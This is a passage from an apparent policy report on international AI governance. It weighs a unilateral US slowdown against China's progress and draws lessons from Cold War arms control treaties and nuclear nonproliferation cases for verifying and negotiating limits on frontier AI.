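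### What restraint would cost if China did not follow

Trump's objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. How soon depends on the size of the US lead, probably four to nine months, and on how much American companies slow down. This simple estimate assumes that Chinese laboratories keep advancing at the frontier's present speed:

| Speed of US companies | Level after, with a 4-month lead | With a 7-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
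|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 16 months | 28 months | 36 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Full stop | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |

Under this assumption, every month of delay shortens the US lead by a month. If American companies had a seven-month lead and slowed to half speed, China would catch up after 14 months, and the frontier would then be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work without giving up the US lead, but the lead is too small for that. American companies could slow down that much and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, willingly or because of export controls.

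If US companies went to half speed and China's progress slowed by a fifth because its laboratories had less to learn from American models, a seven-month US lead would last about 23 months and allow nearly a year of delay. Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead. Once Chinese laboratories caught up, they would have to find their own way forward with far less compute, and American companies could return to full speed.

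The greater harm might be to safety. If the most capable models came from laboratories that used safeguards as weak as Kimi K3's and let anyone download their models, a Western slowdown would only have delayed the danger. This is a good argument against a long slowdown by one side, but a much weaker one against a short, conditional slowdown.

If American companies worked at half speed for six months, they would lose three months of their lead over China, which is tolerable if the lead is seven months but uncomfortable if it is four. The US government could announce beforehand that its companies would speed up again unless China took similar steps that outsiders could check. Independent tests, incident reports and embedded evaluators would reduce the lead much less, because a careful company could accept them without slowing down much. Western governments could require those now, whatever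 China does.

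## When have rival powers agreed to limit weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons several times during the Cold War, even while each was preparing to fight the other. They succeeded mostly with weapons that each could count from outside the other's territory, and mostly once neither expected to win an arms race. This record offers some hope for agreements on AI, but a training run is much harder to see than a missile silo, and companies want powerful models for reasons unrelated to war.

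| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Measurements from outside | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, despite huge Soviet violations |
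| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | US withdrew in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Inspectors | Still in force, with some violations |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads and launchers | Satellites, data exchanges and inspectors | Expired in 2026 |

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a US government committee proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that an international authority, rather than any country, should own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant. A reactor can serve peaceful or military ends, so an inspector would have to judge its owner's intentions. If the authority alone could run the dangerous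 plants, inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else had one.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher by adding fixed penalties and proposing that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the original report had deliberately avoided both subjects. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first.

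In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

Each government had asked the other to take the first risk. A better offer would probably have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme that produced a Soviet bomb in 1949. But there may have been some room for compromise. According to a former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Soviet Union proposed a system in 1947 much like the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. By then neither side was willing to accept the other's ideas.

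### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced the missiles' withdrawal on Moscow radio to save time.

Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried typed messages instead of speech, so each leader had time to read a translation and think. Operators tested it every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, not to join the war. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 would serve much the same purpose.

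The test ban was harder to negotiate because it needed a way to check compliance. Talks on banning all nuclear tests had stalled for years over underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, offered three. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and agreed on the rest of the ban in under two weeks. Each country could detect tests in the air from the radioactive dust they left behind, so neither had to admit inspectors.

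The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had alarmed the public in many countries, but it did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before, nearly all of them underground, and France and China refused to sign. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders can see, such as the public release of dangerous models, could similarly allow development to continue inside companies, though it would make criminals' work harder.

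### SALT and the ABM Treaty

By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and either country could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Missile defences threatened to upset this balance, because a country that expects its rival to shoot down some of its missiles will build more. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, each country agreed to defend no more than two sites, later reduced to one. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) also produced a temporary freeze on launchers, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

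A similar proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to satellites, which by then could count missile silos reliably. Both governments promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. Satellites also exposed a violation in 1983, when the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down.

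The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements out of self-interest. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes three reasons for such agreements (disarmament, stability and advantage) and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the ABM Treaty. SALT I, for instance, froze launchers, which the Soviet Union was building faster, but did not limit warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China might find it easier to agree to keep dangerous AI from everyone else than to limit their own.

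The freeze on launchers soon became outdated because both countries fitted several warheads to each missile. They added thousands of long-range warheads without exceeding the limit on launchers.

### The INF Treaty

Satellites could count missiles in silos, but intermediate-range missiles were smaller and their launchers could drive away at night. In the first round of talks on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

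The second round, from 1985 to 1987, succeeded because both governments changed their minds about that danger. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet leadership, by then under Mikhail Gorbachev, decided that its military opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans greatly reduced their demands and asked for intrusive checks at only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of the others.

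Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted this because they thought they would catch any that mattered.

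Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by June 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. According to US officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia of this in 2014, and Russia denied it. The United States left the treaty in 2019, both because of the alleged violation and because China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

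The slow American response supports a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because America's rivals want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. The 2,692 destroyed missiles are good evidence against that claim. The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer, because detecting a violation achieves little if the government that detects it doesn't respond.

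### New START and what followed

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data.

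Russia mostly kept to the limits anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes US assessments that found no large-scale activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. The United States reached that judgement without inspectors, so intelligence alone can sometimes detect even small violations. But it could draw on years of earlier inspections and data exchanges, which two countries starting from nothing on AI would not have.

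In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months, but nothing lasting came of it. Trump turned down Putin's one-year offer, and no negotiations with Russia or China were under way by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

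If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is very unlikely and expects smaller, gradual increases.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Putin acknowledged that their declaration set no ambitious goals, according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). Washington wants any new treaty to include China, but China refuses to discuss three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have thousands each.

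Cold War negotiators mostly kept nuclear talks separate from other disputes, though not always. The US Senate refused to approve a second SALT treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Russia now says it won't discuss arms control unless broader relations improve. The US-China AI dialogue began within trade talks and has never been kept separate from other disputes.

### Biological and chemical weapons

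In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons added little to the power of a country with a nuclear arsenal, and that their spread could give much poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of Americans. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union and many other countries. The convention did not require inspections.

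The Soviet Union then expanded its programme in secret until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that supposedly made medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, and without inspections he had no good way to find out.

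Nixon still made a sensible decision, because he gave up weapons that he thought the United States didn't need. A government could make similar unilateral promises about AI, such as never letting it launch nuclear weapons. But a government is much less likely to give up frontier AI as a whole unilaterally.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, created an organisation with its own inspectors. They verify that members destroy their chemical weapons. They also visit private factories that handle chemicals useful for making such weapons, and the factories are allowed to cover sensitive equipment during a visit. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

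Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated by not declaring all their weapons. Syria joined in 2013, but its air force later dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns, according to the convention's own investigators. In 2018 an undeclared Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in England. The convention lets any member demand a search of a suspicious site in another country, but in its first 25 years no member did.

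These violations were serious but far smaller than the secret Soviet germ programme. Inspections probably helped limit them, as did the end of the Cold War, which removed much of the reason to keep large chemical stocks.

Countries also spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

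### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman point out that fear of cheating can't fully explain why most attempts at arms control fail, because an honest state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere. States refuse because inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy in a war. An agreement therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easy to attack.

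In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out the discount on future gains, a state keeps an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the most that the other side could offer as a reward for keeping the agreement, which a cheat would lose.
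- G is what the state gains by getting the weapon.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose, for example, that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitoring must catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20%, it must catch at least 87.5%. If the inspected state can't safely allow monitoring that would catch more than 60%, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. Weapons that a state can build quickly are therefore much harder to limit, because a secret attempt to build them is more likely to succeed.

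Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They never limited military aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have solved this, as Allied inspectors in defeated Germany had shown. But Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

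Iraq is their most worrying case. Saddam Hussein had halted his banned weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and security service because he feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had in fact infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war. Similarly, if China refused to let inspectors into its data centres, that alone wouldn't prove it was cheating.

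The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the pattern matters. But the theory doesn't predict when governments will change their minds about the dangers of inspection. The missiles under discussion in 1987 were much the same as in 1983, and the main change was in the Soviet leadership. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit the theory neatly either, since countries signed it without any good way to check compliance, though the theory would predict the Soviet cheating that followed.

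Coe and Vaynman also find in their model that if monitoring exposed cheating at once and revealed nothing else, an agreement would work however tempting it was to cheat, because the victim would be no worse off than without an agreement. This partly answers Hunter Ash's objection that a country which kept its promise not to build AGI would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash's worry is still justified if cheats can stay hidden for long.

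Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to make inspection less dangerous. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state is complying, although both sides would have to trust it. Better sensors could allow more monitoring from a distance. Open societies are easier to watch, so Washington would probably gain more from inspections than Beijing, and Beijing would be warier of them. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections for the same reason.

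### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to that history for lessons. Critics often say the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful, but Hatz argues that researchers can also learn from the differences by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

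Unlike the first nuclear weapons, which governments built, frontier AI is built by private companies. Fujimoto and Benz worry that companies competing for first place may undervalue national interests. Inspectors can still visit private sites, as they do with chemical factories. Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to be easier to open to inspectors than military ones, because they usually hold fewer military secrets. That advantage is smaller for AI, because some laboratories now work with armed forces and a visitor who copied a model's weights would have the model itself.

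AI's civilian value is a bigger obstacle. Destroying a missile costs the economy nothing, but limiting AI means giving up useful products, so AI resembles the aircraft of the 1930s more than the battleships. Coe and Vaynman note that banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have made land forces easy to check between the wars but might have cost too much. A halt to all AI development has the same drawback. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons rather than chemicals and applies its strictest rules only to the few substances with hardly any peaceful use. An AI agreement could similarly cover only the largest training runs, although these also produce the most valuable models.

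AI also changes much faster than diplomats negotiate. The SALT talks took two and a half years, several times longer than China's current lag behind the United States in AI. A limit on AI could become outdated even sooner than the freeze on launchers did, so it should be easy to update. In 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the type of nerve agent used in England to its list of chemicals. Rapid progress also makes secret projects more likely to succeed before anyone notices, so in Coe and Vaynman's model, better monitoring is needed.

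The most important difference between AI models and missiles may be that models can be copied. Once inspectors have watched workers crush a missile, it is gone, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors could have a copy on a disk elsewhere. It is therefore almost impossible to verify that rivals have destroyed the AI models they already have. Biological weapons are a closer comparison here than nuclear weapons, because a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock of germs from one hidden vial. Limits on future training are more promising, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips. Hatz cites researchers who would control chips much as governments control uranium. However, chips give off no radiation to detect, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training.

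The world has seen what nuclear weapons do to a city, but AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may give no such demonstration before governments have to act. This makes agreement harder, though even after Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan failed. The Cuban Missile Crisis led to agreements within a year, perhaps because both leaders had felt the danger themselves. If an AI accident frightened only one government, that government might just suspect the other of causing it.

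### Lessons that still apply to AI

The Baruch Plan is the clearest warning for Western governments. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. By contrast, they think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Chinese state media voiced the same suspicion as Moscow about Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, so a Western proposal to slow down will need to offer China something in return.

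Secrecy would not delay rivals for long. Toby Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. Ord therefore advises against putting off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives and relying on secrecy to hold rivals back long enough to finish it.

In the INF talks, the Americans first asked for access to everything and got nothing, then worked out the least they needed to see, which suggests how to negotiate checks. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the neutron detector, because no measurement that all experts accept can show in advance whether a model is dangerous. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz's review also covers, thinks AI checks could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if governments focus on hardware and start preparing the methods now.

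Rival powers may have to move quickly when a chance to agree comes. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the years from 1944 to 1951, when serious people proposed putting nuclear technology under the control of an international body. Such ideas can become respectable when a technology is disruptive enough and international politics is in crisis, but the opportunity can soon pass. Negotiators were able to finish the 1963 test ban treaty in under two weeks partly because their governments had already spent years working out what they could and couldn't verify.

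## What has made states give up nuclear programmes and other dangerous technologies?

States have most often given up nuclear programmes under pressure from a country they depended on for security. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American threats because they relied on American protection. North Korea relied on the United States for almost nothing and built a bomb despite decades of sanctions. China depends far less on Western countries than South Korea did, so the nuclear record suggests that the West has more leverage over smaller AI powers than over China.

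### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but they had to work towards disarmament and help other members with peaceful nuclear technology. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and many thought this was unfair. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

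Nearly all countries have joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Most had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and membership gave them access to reactors and fuel, and some confidence that their neighbours weren't building one. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and only North Korea has left (CSIS, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*).

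Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it with visits, cameras and seals. At first the inspectors checked little beyond what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test for traces of nuclear material, but members can decline to sign it.

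The system also relies on suppliers' export controls. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell sensitive items only to buyers who accepted inspections, and to be especially careful about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. These controls slowed nuclear programmes but had gaps. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

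Some writers want a similar bargain for AI. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out. Other researchers in Hatz's review warn that such a club could divide the world into haves and have-nots, which was Argentina's complaint. AI is also harder to share safely than nuclear power, because a power reactor can't be used as a bomb, but an AI model that helps a hospital may also help a hacker. Members could reduce this problem by offering access to a model over the internet and keeping the weights, much as nuclear suppliers prefer selling reactor fuel to selling enrichment plants.

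### Does the treaty itself stop anyone?

Very few NPT members have tried to build a bomb, but that doesn't prove the treaty stopped them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and were then hindered by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In the third type, a later government regretted that its predecessor had joined, but leaving would have revealed its plans. Researchers can't easily tell these types apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

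Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then comparing members with non-members that looked very similar. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed constant for ten years, about 50% of non-members would start a programme, compared with 11% of members.

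The gap is probably too large to reflect the treaty alone, since no statistical model can fully account for how much a leader privately wants a bomb. But CSIS notes that hidden factors would have to be quite strong to reverse the result. The treaty probably helped, partly by making it harder for a later government to change course. An AI treaty could be useful for the same reason, even if most of its signatories had no frontier projects to give up.

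### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of the American troops in South Korea. The country's ruler, Park Chung-hee, doubted that the rest would stay and started a secret nuclear weapons programme. South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor and to reconsider the whole relationship, including military protection. Park cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

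Taiwan began its nuclear programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It promised Washington in 1976 that it would not extract plutonium, but some secret work continued. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for arms and for fuel for its power stations.

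The United States ended both programmes by threatening to withdraw its protection, but doubts about that protection had helped to start South Korea's. A government that makes this threat too often may therefore convince an ally that it needs its own weapons.

### Why the successes are hard to see

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions works mainly by deterring countries from starting a nuclear weapons programme. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that required penalties for countries that tried to get the bomb. Leaders whose countries depended on American trade and protection could see what they would lose, so they didn't start. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, so sanctions failed against them, which made sanctions look useless.

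Suppose ten states want a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea because it threatens sanctions. The other two go ahead, and neither stops when the United States imposes sanctions. Counting only the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of zero, even though the threat of sanctions stopped eight of the ten states.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The broad trend fits the argument. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

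However, the NPT and the suppliers' controls also spread in the 1970s, so sanctions can't explain the whole trend. The effect of the threat is also hard to separate from the effect of the protection, because a country that the United States defends has less need of a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan are stronger evidence than the trend, since both had started work on a bomb and stopped when Washington insisted.

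Threats can also stop a programme already under way, but only in narrow circumstances. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that this can happen when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

### Pakistan and North Korea

The United States cut most aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment programme. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for sending weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. It cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

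Pakistan learned that the United States would overlook its nuclear programme when it wanted something else more. China could draw a similar conclusion about AI safety if Washington raised the issue one month and dropped it the next in exchange for soybean purchases.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but the reactors ran far behind schedule, and the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

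UN sanctions have not reversed North Korea's nuclear programme. Nearly all of the country's trade is with China, which dislikes the programme but is more afraid of North Korea collapsing. North Korea's leaders can also shift the economic harm from sanctions onto a population that can't vote them out. The 1994 deal was imperfect, but it held back plutonium production for longer than any threat did.

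### Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory. Moscow kept the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and a lot of money to turn the warheads into a force of its own. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia. In return it got fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling missiles and silos, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it.

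These were assurances rather than guarantees, because nobody promised to defend Ukraine if a signatory broke its word. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and other Western countries sent weapons and money, but no troops to fight.

Libya gave up a much less advanced programme. By 2003 it had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from Khan's network but had not enriched any significant amount of uranium. Libya had been under American sanctions for years, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted foreign investment in oil. In March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, Libya approached British intelligence about its weapons programmes. In October American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi renounced the programme. The United States lifted most of its sanctions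 the following year.

Historians still argue over whether sanctions, the Iraq war or the intercepted ship mattered most in Libya's decision to disarm. Libya had already offered to discuss its weapons in 1999, which suggests that the war was not the only reason. Other governments remember Gaddafi's fate better than his reasons for disarming. NATO countries bombed his forces during an uprising in 2011, and rebels killed him. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade.

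### The Iran deal and its collapse

For years the United States had little success pressing Iran by itself, partly because it traded little with the country and was unwilling to punish its allies. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) notes that Washington exempted European companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, so Iran could still get Western money and technology. Iran's oil exports fell by about half after the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil in 2012 and Asian buyers cut their purchases under American pressure.

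In July 2015, Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, give up 98% of its enriched uranium and accept much closer inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits.

Trump left the deal in May 2018 anyway and brought back American sanctions. A reviewer for the scholarly forum ISSF says this showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

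That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. A longer war began on 28 February 2026. It included further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that in June American officials read out a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

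By late November, talks between Iran and the US had stalled over Iran's uranium, as webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports. Iran's security chief has insisted that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

The bombing set back enrichment but left the world knowing much less about the programme. The IAEA can no longer establish how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the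 United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

This matters for AI because some strategists want states to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hatz discusses one such proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips, but copies of the models could survive elsewhere, and the victim would be unlikely to let inspectors in afterwards.

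### Why promises matter as much as threats

A threat to punish a state unless it disarms works only if the state also believes that disarming will leave it better off. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has undermined this belief by punishing Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes. In the 1970s the United States mainly had to convince other states that it would impose sanctions, but now it also has to convince them that it would lift sanctions if they complied.

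Suppose a nuclear programme is worth 60 to a government and sanctions cost it 100. The government gains by giving up the programme only if there is more than a 60% chance that the other side will keep its word and lift the sanctions. If the sanctions cost 200, the threshold falls to 30%, so harsher sanctions can make up for some distrust.

But they can't easily outweigh a government's fear of being destroyed. Suppose the government also sees a 5% chance that disarming will lead to its overthrow, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. That raises its expected loss from disarming by 50, to 110. With sanctions at 100, disarming is no longer worthwhile even if relief is certain, because the government would gain only 100.

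Ukraine gave up warheads it didn't control, and Libya gave up a programme that had never produced a working bomb. South Africa dismantled six bombs of its own around 1990, and nobody invaded it. Many people therefore go too far when they take Ukraine and Libya as proof that a state should never give up an advantage. But leaders act on what they believe these cases show, and Chinese leaders have surely noticed them.

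A government that distrusts the other side will prefer restraint that it can undo. Under the 2015 deal, Iran kept thousands of centrifuges and went on enriching uranium to a low level, so it could expand enrichment after the United States left the deal. Ukraine couldn't get its warheads back after giving them up. China and the United States are therefore both more likely to agree to pause certain training runs than to surrender the chips they would use for them. A reversible pause protects the world less well than surrendering chips would, but governments might accept one.

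### How often do sanctions work in general?

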